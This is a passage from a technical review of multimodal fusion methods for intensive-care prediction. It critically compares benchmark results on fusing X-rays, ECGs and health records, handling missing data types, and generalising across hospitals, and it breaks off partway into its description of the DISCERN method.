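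Kim and colleagues describe LeMoF as robust because it did well with many encoders and in patients with different diseases. They compared it with five other fusion methods, using 20 pairs of encoders. LeMoF had the highest accuracy with all 20 pairs and the highest AUROC with 16. The table shows the five pairs that use WaveNet, a convolutional network, for the ECG. The best of the other methods may differ between columns.

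| Encoder for the records | LeMoF, AUROC | Best rival, AUROC | LeMoF, accuracy | Best rival, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.657 | 0.649 | 0.670 | 0.602 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.692 | 0.645 | 0.689 | 0.548 |
| TPC | 0.681 | 0.697 | 0.680 | 0.647 |
| TabNet | 0.618 | 0.606 | 0.653 | 0.647 |
| TabTransformer | 0.652 | 0.642 | 0.666 | 0.584 |

TPC, a convolutional network for time series, is the exception. With TPC, LeMoF had a lower AUROC than all five other methods with every ECG encoder (0.680 to 0.684, compared with 0.683 to 0.697). The other methods also performed best with TPC. A developer free to choose any combination would therefore get the highest AUROC, 0.697, from one of the other methods, since LeMoF's best result was 0.692.

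LeMoF's advantage in accuracy may come partly from where its predictions fall relative to the classification threshold. The full model and its attention part alone ranked patients with diabetes almost equally well (AUROC 0.686 and 0.684). The full model had higher accuracy (0.679 versus 0.638) but a lower F1 score (0.561 versus 0.624). Moving the threshold can produce this pattern without any new information about the patients.

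The ECG itself added little. Across ten diseases, the full model's AUROC exceeded that of a records-only model by 0 to 0.008, averaging 0.005. The gain was zero for heart failure, where an ECG might seem especially relevant.

These tests do not show that the method is robust across hospitals. All the patients came from Boston, and Kim and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, so a gain of 0.005 could be due to chance. Changing the encoder tests whether the method depends on a particular network, but not whether it works with different ECG machines, charting habits or admission rules. Picking the best level may even add a risk, because an early ECG layer that responds to fine detail is probably more sensitive to a machine's filters than a later one.

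### How much fusion gains with complete data

In the broadest comparison, a benchmark called CareBench, Yin and colleagues tested 14 fusion methods against three single-modality models on 7,149 Boston ICU stays of at least 48 hours, all with both health records and a chest X-ray. The tasks included predicting death in hospital and phenotyping, which here means identifying which of 25 conditions a patient has, with diagnosis codes as the reference.

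| Model | Phenotyping, AUPRC | Phenotyping, AUROC | Death, AUPRC | Death, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only, Transformer | 0.472 | 0.724 | 0.447 | 0.821 |
| Records only, LSTM | 0.452 | 0.715 | 0.451 | 0.803 |
| X-ray only | 0.400 | 0.668 | 0.225 | 0.688 |
| "Late fusion" (concatenation) | 0.489 | 0.738 | 0.433 | 0.823 |
| MedFuse | 0.478 | 0.732 | 0.472 | 0.851 |
| DrFuse | 0.493 | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.838 |
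| AUG | 0.493 | 0.742 | 0.474 | 0.836 |
| InfoReg | 0.495 | 0.741 | 0.480 | 0.829 |

For phenotyping, InfoReg improved AUPRC by 0.023 over the best records-only model. Plain concatenation improved it by 0.017, so about three quarters of the gain came from adding the X-ray and a quarter from InfoReg's better training method. Four of the 14 fusion methods did no better than records alone, so a poor design can lose the benefit of the image.

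For predicting death, concatenation had a lower AUPRC than either records-only model, while InfoReg's AUPRC was 0.029 higher than the better of those two. The choice of method seems to matter more for this task, but the evidence is weaker because gains were often not statistically significant and results varied noticeably between training runs. The best method also depends on the measure, since DrFuse had the highest AUPRC and MedFuse the highest AUROC.

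Two features of the benchmark probably exaggerate the benefit of complex methods. Taking the best of 14 results on the same test patients favours results that are high by chance. Yin and colleagues also searched for good settings only for methods that have special settings of their own, including InfoReg, AUG and DrFuse, so they did no such search for concatenation.

The records-only models may also have been weaker than necessary. Their final inputs include vital signs, the coma scale, heart rhythm, urine output, oxygen settings, weight and glucose, but no laboratory tests other than glucose. An X-ray could add less to records that also contain creatinine, lactate and bilirubin.

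The gains are concentrated in a few conditions, as the AUPRCs show.

| Condition | Records only (better model) | X-ray only | Concatenation | InfoReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Heart failure | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.310 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.406 |
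| Liver disease | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.369 | 0.378 |
| Pneumonia | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| Sepsis | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Shock | 0.575 | 0.418 | 0.575 | 0.574 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.601 | 0.215 | 0.574 | 0.586 |

Fusing X-rays with records helps most when the X-ray is informative on its own. For heart failure, X-rays and records predicted about equally well, and combining them was clearly better than using either alone. For shock, adding the X-ray did not improve predictions, and for diabetes with complications, both fusion models did worse than records alone.

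The gain over records alone was largest for conduction disorders, but it may not reflect the disease itself. Doctors treat some of these disorders with pacemakers, which are easy to see on an X-ray. An image encoder that detects pacemakers would do well in Boston but miss untreated patients, much like a pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains.

Yin and colleagues attribute the better results of advanced methods to interactions between modalities, and give pneumonia as an example. For pneumonia, DrFuse scored 0.500, slightly above concatenation at 0.493, and InfoReg scored the same as concatenation. Averaged over the 25 conditions, concatenation ranked fifth of the 17 models, so it is a reasonable starting point. The benefit of fusion shrinks when most patients lack an X-ray.

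Other comparisons of fusion designs, including the one by Elsharief and colleagues, use patients from the same hospital. In *CLIMB*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested late fusion, a small shared network and cross-attention on images, text and time series from MIMIC-IV. They found that complex designs did better on harder tasks.

### Early and late fusion across databases

Zhu and colleagues compared early and late fusion on data from other hospitals. They trained models on one ICU database, either eICU or MIMIC-IV, to predict death from the first 48 hours of records, and tested them on the other database. The early-fusion model joined all the inputs and passed them through one network. The late-fusion model added the log-odds from five networks, one for each group of inputs.

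The five groups appear to be demographics, bedside measurements, laboratory values, medicines and procedures. All five come from the structured record, so the comparison includes no images, ECGs or notes.

| Training and test data | Measure | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU to MIMIC-IV | AUROC | 0.808 ± 0.002 | 0.793 ± 0.011 |
| eICU to MIMIC-IV | AUPRC | 0.467 ± 0.012 | 0.473 ± 0.018 |
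| eICU to MIMIC-IV | Log loss | 0.342 ± 0.009 | 0.351 ± 0.029 |
| MIMIC-IV to eICU | AUROC | 0.783 ± 0.015 | 0.792 ± 0.001 |
| MIMIC-IV to eICU | AUPRC | 0.394 ± 0.027 | 0.411 ± 0.004 |
| MIMIC-IV to eICU | Log loss | 0.373 ± 0.057 | 0.347 ± 0.042 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs. Early fusion had the higher AUROC in transfer to MIMIC-IV and late fusion in transfer to eICU, so neither design was consistently better. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

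One plausible explanation for the pattern is that a model trained on many eICU hospitals can learn which interactions hold generally, while one trained only on Boston patients may learn interactions specific to that hospital. Late fusion by addition cannot represent such interactions. But the eICU models also had more than twice as many training stays (about 18,600 to 22,000, compared with 7,100 to 8,500), and more data generally favours flexible models. The early and late models also differed in size.

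Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison with brain scans. They trained models to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease using scans, demographics, behaviour, genetics and medical history. They tested them on 217 patients from the oldest 15% of each diagnosis group, which measured performance under a shift in age rather than at a new hospital. AUROC was 0.738 with early fusion, 0.747 with late fusion and 0.734 without the scan. The model without the scan had the best log loss, at 0.897, compared with 0.917 for early fusion and 0.909 for late fusion. Adding the scan therefore slightly improved the ranking but not the predicted risks.

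CareBench includes X-rays but covers only one hospital, while the eICU comparison covers many hospitals but includes only structured records. Neither measures how the fusion design changes the effect of a new scanner.

### Selecting a design for another hospital

Developers should start with three models that share the same encoders: records only, late fusion, and concatenation followed by one nonlinear layer. They should tune all three with equal effort. Gates, attention, separation of shared information, and balancing are worth adding only if they lower log loss at hospitals left out of training by more than the variation between runs.

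When data come from only one hospital, late fusion with a modest, fixed weight on the image score is the more cautious choice. It misses some interactions between data types, but staff at the target hospital can inspect and correct each data type's score separately. Joint fusion is easier to justify when clinicians can name an interaction that should hold everywhere, such as the link between fever and a shadow on the lung, and when the joint model clearly outperforms late fusion at the development hospital.

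Before transferring a model, developers can test each design on the altered ECGs and X-rays from the device checks, altering one modality at a time, and compare how much the final log-odds and any gate or attention weights change. If two designs perform about equally well on unaltered data, the one whose predicted risks change less is the safer choice.

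## Handling a data type that some patients or hospitals lack

Most comparisons of fusion designs use patients who have every data type, but many patients lack at least one. CareBench, the benchmark of Yin and colleagues, contains 26,947 intensive care stays, and only 7,149 (27%) had a chest X-ray from around the time of ICU admission. A model for routine care must handle the other 73% and still work at a hospital that orders X-rays for different reasons.

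### Why absence carries information

Doctors usually order an X-ray because they suspect a problem or because a protocol requires one, for example after inserting a breathing tube. A patient may also have no X-ray because no radiographer is on duty. *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring of Critical Care* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives equipment failure, late documentation, corrupted data and privacy restrictions as other reasons a data type may be missing. If doctors order X-rays on suspicion, a patient without one is probably healthier than average, but if X-rays depend on staffing, a missing one has little to do with the patient's condition.

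*Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) measured these differences in 20,000 Boston patients who left hospital alive, all of whom had structured records.

| Data besides structured records | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | In ICU again within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% |
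| Radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| Both documents | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% |
| Both documents and a chest X-ray | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Whether missing documents indicate lower risk depends on the outcome. Patients with only structured records returned to the hospital almost as often as those with both documents, but went to the ICU less than a third as often.

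Whether a patient has an X-ray on file also depends on how the database was built. The X-ray collection linked to these records covers only emergency patients from 2011 to 2016, while the cohort runs from 2008 to 2019. An image may therefore be missing only because the patient came to the hospital outside those years. A model that learns from such gaps is partly learning how the database was built, which doesn't help it make predictions at another hospital.

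### Absent for one patient, absent everywhere, or present but unusable

When only some patients lack an X-ray, the model must predict well both with and without one. The hospital can check the model's predictions for each group separately because it has patients in both.

A hospital that cannot supply any X-rays needs a model that uses only records. Mamandipoor and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their model on eICU and HiRID, which have no images. Methods that estimate the missing image are of limited use here because they were trained only on images from the development hospital.

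An X-ray may also be present but out of date or corrupted. CareBench accepts images taken up to 24 hours before ICU admission and makes its prediction of death 48 hours after admission, so an image can be up to 72 hours old by then. A patient's lungs can change greatly in that time. Software that checks only whether a file exists will treat an old or damaged image as usable and won't apply any of the remedies for missing data. Developers should set a maximum age and basic quality checks for each data type, and treat anything that fails them as missing.

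### Zeros, learned stand-ins and random hiding

The simplest remedy is to replace the missing encoder output with zeros. In a model with one linear fusion layer, zeros add nothing to the log-odds, which can bias the prediction. Suppose every training patient had an X-ray and the image score added an average of 0.5 to the log-odds. The prediction for a patient without an X-ray then omits that 0.5, so a risk that should be 27% comes out as 18%. Including patients without X-rays in training lets the model correct for this.

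When a patient lacks a data type, a model can fill the gap with zeros or with a learned stand-in, a fixed list of numbers that training adjusts along with the model's weights. Hayat and colleagues tested both in a joint-fusion model. For predicting mortality, the AUROC was 0.843 with zeros and 0.853 with a learned stand-in. For identifying patients' conditions, zeros did slightly better (0.756 versus 0.752), so the choice seems to matter little.

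Modality dropout hides whole data types at random during training, so the model learns to predict without them. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model that predicts death within 48 hours from structured data, physiological time series, X-rays and text. They kept all four types in half of the training samples, and hid one type in 20%, two in 20% and three in 10%. Average AUROC on validation patients across all 14 incomplete combinations of data types rose from 0.786 to 0.812.

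The proportion of data types hidden during training also matters. Sharma, Maheshwari and Manali (2026), in *GLR-MM*, predicted death in 9,620 Boston ICU stays from five data types. With half of the data types removed at testing, the model trained with 50% removed had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.854 for the model trained with 10% removed. The model trained with 50% removed was also better on complete data (0.876 versus 0.861).

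These figures probably understate the harm of missing data. Sharma and colleagues averaged each patient's prediction over ten random removals, so nearly every data type contributed to the average at least once. In practice, a patient without an X-ray gets a single prediction made without any X-ray data.

### Networks that accept any combination

MedFuse's fusion LSTM processes a patient's records before the X-ray, so if the X-ray is missing, the sequence ends after the records and the model needs no substitute for it.

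Hayat and colleagues got the best results when they trained the combined network with only a small share of the patients who lacked X-rays. For predicting mortality, including 10% of these patients instead of all of them raised AUROC on the full test set from 0.861 to 0.874. A likely reason is modality imbalance, since a network that rarely receives X-rays during training has little chance to learn from them.

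In another test, MedFuse's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.833 when X-rays were withheld for test patients who had them. The model lost most of the benefit of the X-rays but still scored slightly above an LSTM that used only records, which reached 0.825. For identifying conditions, it scored slightly below the LSTM, at 0.740 compared with 0.746.

Flex-MoE is a mixture of experts, which contains several small networks and a router that selects a few of them for each patient. The selection depends partly on which data types are available, and learned stand-ins replace the missing ones. Four data types can occur in 15 combinations, so each expert usually handles several combinations. Palo and colleagues used eight experts and activated two per patient.

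Rare combinations of data types remain a problem for such networks. Only five of Liang and colleagues' 20,000 patients had an X-ray but neither document, which is too few for a network to learn from.

### Estimating the missing image from similar patients

M3Care estimates the missing representation, not the image itself, in four steps:

1. Encode the data types that the patient has.
2. Compare the patient with others, using a measure of similarity that the model learns for the prediction task.
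3. Combine the X-ray representations of the most similar patients who have one.
4. Merge this estimate with the patient's own data, using learned weights.

In Palo and colleagues' version, the search covers up to 2,048 training patients and uses the eight most similar.

GLR-MM adds a second estimate, calculated from the patient's own remaining data, and a gate that mixes the two estimates. With half of the data types removed, AUROC was about 0.87 whether the model used either estimate alone or both. MUSE, a graph-based method without this kind of reconstruction, had a lower AUROC than GLR-MM when half of the data types were missing (0.864 versus 0.873) but a higher one when 10% were missing (0.873 versus 0.859).

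An estimated X-ray cannot reveal a finding that only the real image would show, such as a small collapsed lung in a patient with normal vital signs. The estimate will also tend to look too abnormal if doctors order X-rays when they suspect a problem, because it is based on similar patients whose doctors were worried enough to order one. Yang and colleagues attach a learned marker to every generated representation so that later layers can give it less weight than real data.

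Results for M3Care vary widely between studies. In CareBench, it had one of the two highest AUPRCs for identifying conditions. When Palo and colleagues tested it on detecting an enlarged heart, its AUROC without laboratory values was 0.473, which is worse than guessing.

### Weighing each source by its uncertainty

Palo and colleagues' own method also learns how much to trust each data type. Each encoder produces a list of estimates, and every estimate μ comes with a variance. The precision τ is 1 divided by the variance. A separate small network gives the data type a reliability weight r between 0 and 1. For each position in the list, the combined values are:

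precision = 1 + Σ rτ

mean = Σ rτμ / (1 + Σ rτ)

The sums include only the data types that are present. The 1 comes from a starting assumption that the value is near 0, which keeps the result close to 0 when there is little evidence.

Suppose the records give an estimate of 1 and the X-ray gives 3, both with a precision of 4. The records have a reliability weight of 0.75.

| X-ray | Combined mean | Combined variance |
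|---|---|---|
| Present, reliability 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Present, reliability 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Absent | 0.75 | 0.25 |

As the X-ray's reliability weight falls, the result moves smoothly towards what it would be without an X-ray. The formula guarantees this, but the network may still fail to recognise a bad image.

The table shows AUROCs for predicting death within 48 hours, averaged over five training runs. The "missing" column averages the 14 incomplete combinations of data types. The "corrupted" column averages tests in which the researchers added noise to one data type and deleted part of it.

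| Method | Complete | Missing | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.860 | 0.754 | 0.847 |
| Modality dropout | 0.862 | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| DrFuse | 0.854 | 0.753 | 0.843 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.869 | 0.783 | 0.859 |
| Reliability-aware fusion | 0.869 | 0.798 | 0.856 |

With missing data, the new method led Flex-MoE by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.029). But Flex-MoE had the higher AUPRC (0.170 compared with 0.161), so it was better at giving high ranks to the patients who died. For detecting an enlarged heart from X-rays, ECGs and laboratory values, reliability-aware fusion and DrFuse both scored 0.701 with missing data.

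Much of the method's robustness comes from hiding data types during training. The reliability weight raised AUROC on incomplete validation data by a further 0.015 when the researchers also trained the model's predictions from incomplete data to match those from complete data. Without that training, the weight slightly lowered AUROC.

The learned weights did not reliably detect corrupted data. When Palo and colleagues replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, their average weight fell from 0.37 to 0.11, as it should. Moderate noise on the ECG lowered its weight from 0.45 to 0.36, but severe noise raised it to 0.51. The ECG's contribution to the combined precision nearly doubled despite the worse signal, and AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.745. The training data did not label which signals were bad, and the prediction depends only on the product of r and τ, so r has no fixed meaning as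 a quality score. A hospital still needs separate checks for noisy signals.

### A separate records-only model

The most transparent remedy is to keep two models, one for patients with an X-ray and one that uses only records. Hayat and colleagues compared such a pair with MedFuse alone and found similar results, though the pair was slightly better at identifying conditions. The hospital can calibrate each model separately, and a fault in the X-ray system cannot affect the records-only model. However, a patient's predicted risk may jump when an X-ray arrives, simply because the software has switched models.

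Developers must choose which patients to train the fallback model on. If they use only patients without X-rays, its predictions will depend on the development hospital's ordering habits. If they use all patients and leave out any marker for the X-ray, it estimates risk from the records whether or not a doctor ordered an image. This version suits a hospital with no X-ray data. At a hospital where doctors order X-rays when they suspect disease, it will tend to overestimate the risk of patients without one, but staff can correct this by recalibrating it on those patients.

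### What fusion adds when most patients have no X-ray

CareBench shows that X-rays change average performance little when three quarters of stays lack one. The table covers all 26,947 stays, split into training, validation and test sets.

| Model | Conditions, AUPRC | Death, AUPRC | Death, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only, Transformer | 0.479 | 0.504 | 0.867 |
| "Late fusion" (concatenation) | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.867 |
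| MedFuse | 0.469 | 0.508 | 0.874 |
| M3Care | 0.488 | 0.499 | 0.869 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.484 | 0.507 | 0.868 |
| DrFuse | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.874 |
| InfoReg | 0.488 | 0.511 | 0.871 |

For predicting death, MedFuse improved AUROC over records alone by 0.030 among patients who all had X-rays, but by only 0.007 across all patients. The smaller gain is roughly what one would expect, since only about a quarter of all patients had X-rays and could benefit. Averaging over all patients can therefore make a useful image model look almost worthless, so developers should report the gain separately for patients who have the image.

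Yin and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that models need a special design to make use of incomplete data. InfoReg has no mechanism for missing data and received zeros in place of absent images, yet it had the highest AUPRC for predicting death and tied for the highest for identifying conditions. MedFuse, which has such a mechanism, was worse at identifying conditions than a model using records alone.

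In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues removed between 0% and 80% of the X-rays and measured AUPRC for identifying conditions. They did not run this test for predicting death. Performance fell as they removed more images, but more slowly for InfoReg and AUG, which counter modality imbalance, than for DrFuse and M3Care, which were designed for missing data. Training the image encoder well seems to matter at least as much as handling missing images. A records-only model is a useful baseline in such tests because its AUPRC of 0.472 among patients with X-rays stays the same however many images are removed.

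### Using the pattern of absence as an input

Liang and colleagues deliberately use the information in missing data. Their model turns the list of available data types into a representation of its own, which controls how much weight each type receives. During training it also hides data types and reconstructs their representations from the rest. After training, a "rectifier" corrects the remaining errors for each combination of data types:

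correction = average of (outcome − predicted risk) among held-out patients with that combination

If the correction exceeds a threshold, the model adds it to the predicted risk. In Liang and colleagues' illustration, patients with only structured records return to hospital 8 percentage points more often than predicted, so the model raises a predicted risk of 30% to 38%.

On the Boston data, AUROC for readmission rose from 0.706 with plain concatenation to 0.735 with the availability pattern, 0.758 with reconstruction and 0.773 with the rectifier and final calibration. The best of 13 other methods reached 0.741. In eICU, the full model's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.946, compared with 0.928 for the best alternative.

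Neither result shows that the pattern transfers. The Boston patients all came from one hospital, where a missing data type meant much the same thing in training and testing. The discharge summaries could date from up to 24 hours after discharge, so the model could not make every prediction at discharge. In eICU, the "modalities" were ten groups of structured variables, such as laboratory values and vital signs. A group counted as missing if more than 80% of its variables were empty. Liang and colleagues did not test a change in missingness between hospitals.

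Such a change could make the rectifier introduce errors. If a target hospital cannot link its notes and images to the model, the model receives only structured records for every patient there. The rectifier would then apply the 8-point correction to all of them, although the reason for it at the development hospital does not apply to them. A developer with data from one hospital should therefore leave out the availability pattern and the rectifier, for the same reason that they should leave out the counts and times of individual measurements.

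### How the share of patients with X-rays changes the average error

The Brier score is an average over patients, so the effect of a different imaging rate is easy to estimate. Suppose a model scores 0.08 for patients with an X-ray and 0.12 for those without. If 80% of patients have one, the overall score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.088. If only 20% do, it is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.112.

This estimate assumes that the two groups' scores stay the same when the hospital images fewer people. They rarely do, because the patients who are no longer imaged differ both from those who still are and from those who never were. In the following example, both hospitals have the same patients, but the development hospital images 80% of them and the target hospital images only the most worrying 20%.

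| Patients | Share | Brier score at the development hospital | Brier score at the target hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most worrying cases | 20% | 0.14 (X-ray) | 0.14 (X-ray) |
| Routine cases | 60% | 0.06 (X-ray) | 0.07 (no X-ray) |
| Patients neither hospital images | 20% | 0.12 (no X-ray) | 0.12 (no X-ray) |
| All patients | 100% | 0.088 | 0.094 |

The development hospital's figures are again 0.08 with an X-ray and 0.12 without, but the overall score rises by only 0.006, instead of 0.024, because the X-ray contributed little in routine cases. If losing it had doubled the score for those cases to 0.12, the overall score would have risen to 0.124, more than the simple estimate predicts. The rise depends on how much the X-ray improves predictions for the patients who would lose it. Developers can estimate this by running the model with and without the image on patients whom the target hospital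 would not have imaged.

### What random removal cannot show

Randomly removing a data type can affect a model's measured performance very differently than its real absence does. AUROC for predicting death fell when Hayat and colleagues randomly removed X-rays from patients who had them, but rose when they instead added patients who had never had an X-ray. The added patients were easier to rank by risk. The same records-only LSTM had an AUROC of 0.825 among patients with X-rays and 0.861 among all patients.

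Random removal also breaks the link between missing data and the patient's condition. It can show whether a model still performs well with less information, but not whether the model has learned to treat a missing X-ray as a sign that the patient is probably healthy. That rule works at a hospital where doctors order X-rays when they suspect a problem, but it becomes dangerous if a staff shortage leaves sick patients without them.

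In real patient data, missing data types also tend to occur together. Of the 1,367 patients with an X-ray in Liang and colleagues' data, only 74 lacked a discharge summary. If having an X-ray were unrelated to having a discharge summary, about 480 would have lacked one. Sharma and colleagues removed each data type independently, so their tests include many combinations of missing data that would seldom occur in a hospital.

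Deleting an image from a database does not undo the care that followed it. If an X-ray revealed pneumonia and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, the prescription stays in the records and the patient still benefits from the treatment. A policy of fewer X-rays might have delayed the diagnosis, which could change the patient's later measurements and chance of survival.

A more realistic test removes X-rays according to the target hospital's actual rule for ordering them, for instance from patients with normal oxygen levels or those who arrive at night. Developers with data from several hospitals can also leave those with unusually high or low imaging rates out of training and test on them. This is the only way to study a hospital that images more patients than the development hospital does, because its X-rays will include people whom the development hospital would never have imaged, and removing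 X-rays from the existing data cannot reproduce those images.

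## Training on several hospitals and checking that repeated runs agree

Developers with data from several hospitals can pool the patients and train as usual, or train across hospitals without moving the records. They can also start from encoders that others have trained, or change the training objective to favour patterns that hold at every hospital. Alternatively, they can train a separate model for each hospital. Three Dutch hospitals each use their own model to predict readmission to intensive care, but *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes this approach as slow, costly and hard for hospitals with few patients.

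### Pooling patients

Ordinary training on pooled data minimises the average error over all patients, so a hospital with ten times as many patients has ten times the influence. In *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021) trained a separate sepsis model on each of four ICU databases from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. For each database, they ran the models from the other three and used the highest score. The average AUROC was 0.761, compared with 0.847 for models tested on held-back patients from their own database. Retraining one model on the pooled databases did no better than the simpler method of taking the highest score.

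Hospitals can get much of the benefit of pooling data by exchanging trained models. However, taking the highest of the models' scores tends to overstate risk, so the combined model needs recalibration.

Pooling data from several hospitals helps less when the outcome depends on local practice. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models had done very well on new patients from many institutions but did much worse at a single hospital, where models trained on local data did well. The difference is probably because whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local protocols.

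### A two-hospital study of kidney injury

In *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, Chen, Bian and Li (2026) pooled 1,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV with 400 from a hospital in Shandong, China. Half of each group had acute kidney injury. The model combines a text encoder with an encoder for 16 laboratory values. The text is a fixed template listing each patient's age, severity scores, other diseases and treatments. The table shows AUROC.

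| Patients scored | Model trained on Boston patients | Model trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| All Boston patients | 0.892 | 0.814 |
| All Shandong patients | 0.749 | 0.875 |
| Held-back test patients | 0.827 (Boston) | 0.722 (both hospitals) |

Adding Shandong patients to the training data seems to have raised AUROC by 0.126 in Shandong and lowered it by 0.078 in Boston. But the first two rows include patients from the training data. The pooled model had trained on about 80% of the Shandong patients and the Boston model on none, so overfitting may explain much of the gain in Shandong. Even the pooled model's AUROC of 0.722 on held-back patients may be too high, because Chen and colleagues kept the version that did best on those patients.

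A fair test would compare both models on the roughly 80 held-back Shandong patients. With so few patients, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about ±0.1, so the test could miss a useful gain.

The Boston model's results in Shandong are a true external test. Its AUROC there was 0.749, compared with 0.737 for a model using only laboratory values. A model using only text scored 0.504, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute the text-only model's poor performance to differences in language and documentation. But both hospitals' text followed the same template, so differences in how they record diagnoses, scores and treatments seem a more likely cause.

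### Training without moving the records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling records. Federated learning lets each hospital keep its records and train its own copy of a shared model. In the most common version, a central server sends the current weights to every hospital, and each hospital adjusts them using its own patients. The server then averages the returned weights and starts another round:

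new weights = Σ (n_h / n) × w_h

Here w_h is the set of weights from hospital h, n_h is its number of patients and n is the total number of patients. If each hospital makes one adjustment based on all its patients, averaging the weights gives the same result as one adjustment on the pooled data. Making many adjustments between rounds reduces communication, but the hospitals' copies of the model can diverge if their patients differ.

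Federated learning should at best match training on pooled data, and it can learn the same shortcuts. The hospitals must still agree on units, time zero and outcome definitions, which is harder when nobody can inspect all the data. The model weights that hospitals share can also reveal information about patients, so some projects encrypt them or add noise.

### Starting from pre-trained encoders

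A pre-trained encoder lets a model use information from other hospitals without access to their records. Dai and colleagues pre-trained encoders on 44 public datasets and then adapted them to ten new datasets using 1, 8 or 32 labelled examples. With labelled data this scarce, their encoders outperformed publicly released ones by up to 29% for ultrasound and 23% for ECGs.

Medical pre-training may matter less when developers have more data. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) predicted death in Boston ICU patients by fitting a logistic regression to the joined outputs of frozen encoders. AUROC was 0.878 with structured data alone. Adding X-rays raised it to 0.880 with an encoder trained on chest X-rays and 0.879 with one trained on general images. Adding radiology reports raised it to 0.888 with a radiology language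 model and 0.894 with a general one.

All of these patients came from one hospital, so the comparison does not show which encoder transfers best. Developers should run the earlier site tests on any encoder they adopt and check that its training data did not include the target hospital's patients. If it did, the later test would not be fully external.

### Objectives that favour stable patterns

Other methods change what training minimises. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error at whichever hospital has the largest error. V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises differences in error between hospitals. CORAL (correlation alignment) makes the encoder's outputs vary in the same way at each hospital. Anchor regression penalises predictions that are too high on average at some hospitals and too low at others.

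In the table, R_h is the average error at hospital h, C_h is the covariance matrix of the encoder's outputs there, and a residual is the outcome minus the prediction. Developers choose β, λ and γ.

| Method | Quantity that training minimises | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Average error over all patients | The target resembles the pooled data |
| GroupDRO | Largest R_h | The target resembles a mixture of the training hospitals |
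| V-REx | Average of R_h + β × variance of R_h | A model with equal errors at the training hospitals will stay reliable elsewhere |
| CORAL | Average error + λ × (squared difference between C_1 and C_2) | Differences between hospitals' representations are not useful for prediction |
| Anchor regression | Sum over hospitals of [Σ residual² + (γ − 1) × n_h × (mean residual)²] | New shifts are linear and run in the same directions as those in the training data |

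Suppose Model A has a log loss of 0.20 at one hospital and 0.40 at another of the same size, while Model B has 0.34 at both. Ordinary training selects A because its average loss is lower, at 0.30. GroupDRO selects B because its largest loss is smaller. V-REx scores A at 0.30 + 0.01β and B at 0.34, so it selects B if β is above 4. B's loss is 0.14 higher than A's at the first hospital and 0.06 lower at the second, so B is the better choice only if the target hospital is more like the second.

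Each assumption can fail in ordinary clinical situations. Outcomes may be harder to predict at one hospital, in which case V-REx penalises a good model for a difference in error it cannot remove. If one hospital admits a wider range of patients, the model's representations of them should vary more, and CORAL may suppress useful information about severity.

### Anchor regression across nine databases

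With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. Larger values of γ put more weight on each hospital's average residual. In theory, the method minimises the worst error over new hospitals whose shifts resemble those in the training data but are larger, and γ sets how much larger.

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) tested anchor regression on nine ICU databases with about 400,000 patients, using the database as the anchor. They also built a version based on decision trees, for which the theory gives no comparable guarantee. For each of six databases, they tested models trained on the other five. They used three unusual databases, including one from a children's hospital in China, only for testing.

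For predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, the tree version with γ above 1 lowered the mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and 3% in the children's hospital. Londschien and colleagues also calculated how many local patients would be needed to train a new model that performed as well. In several databases, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary model. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the anchor models, so these models were still poor there despite the larger percentage gain.

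Developers must choose γ without seeing the target's outcomes. Testing values by leaving out each training database in turn usually led to a choice between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. In the linear version, the best γ also fell about tenfold when Londschien and colleagues made the standard penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger. The gains are therefore what the method can achieve with a good γ, which a developer may not find.

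### DISCERN

DISCERN, the method of Zhu and colleagues, tries to remove the effects of patient selection while keeping the evidence about disease. It has five steps:

1. An encoder turns the modalities into a list of numbers, z, for each patient.
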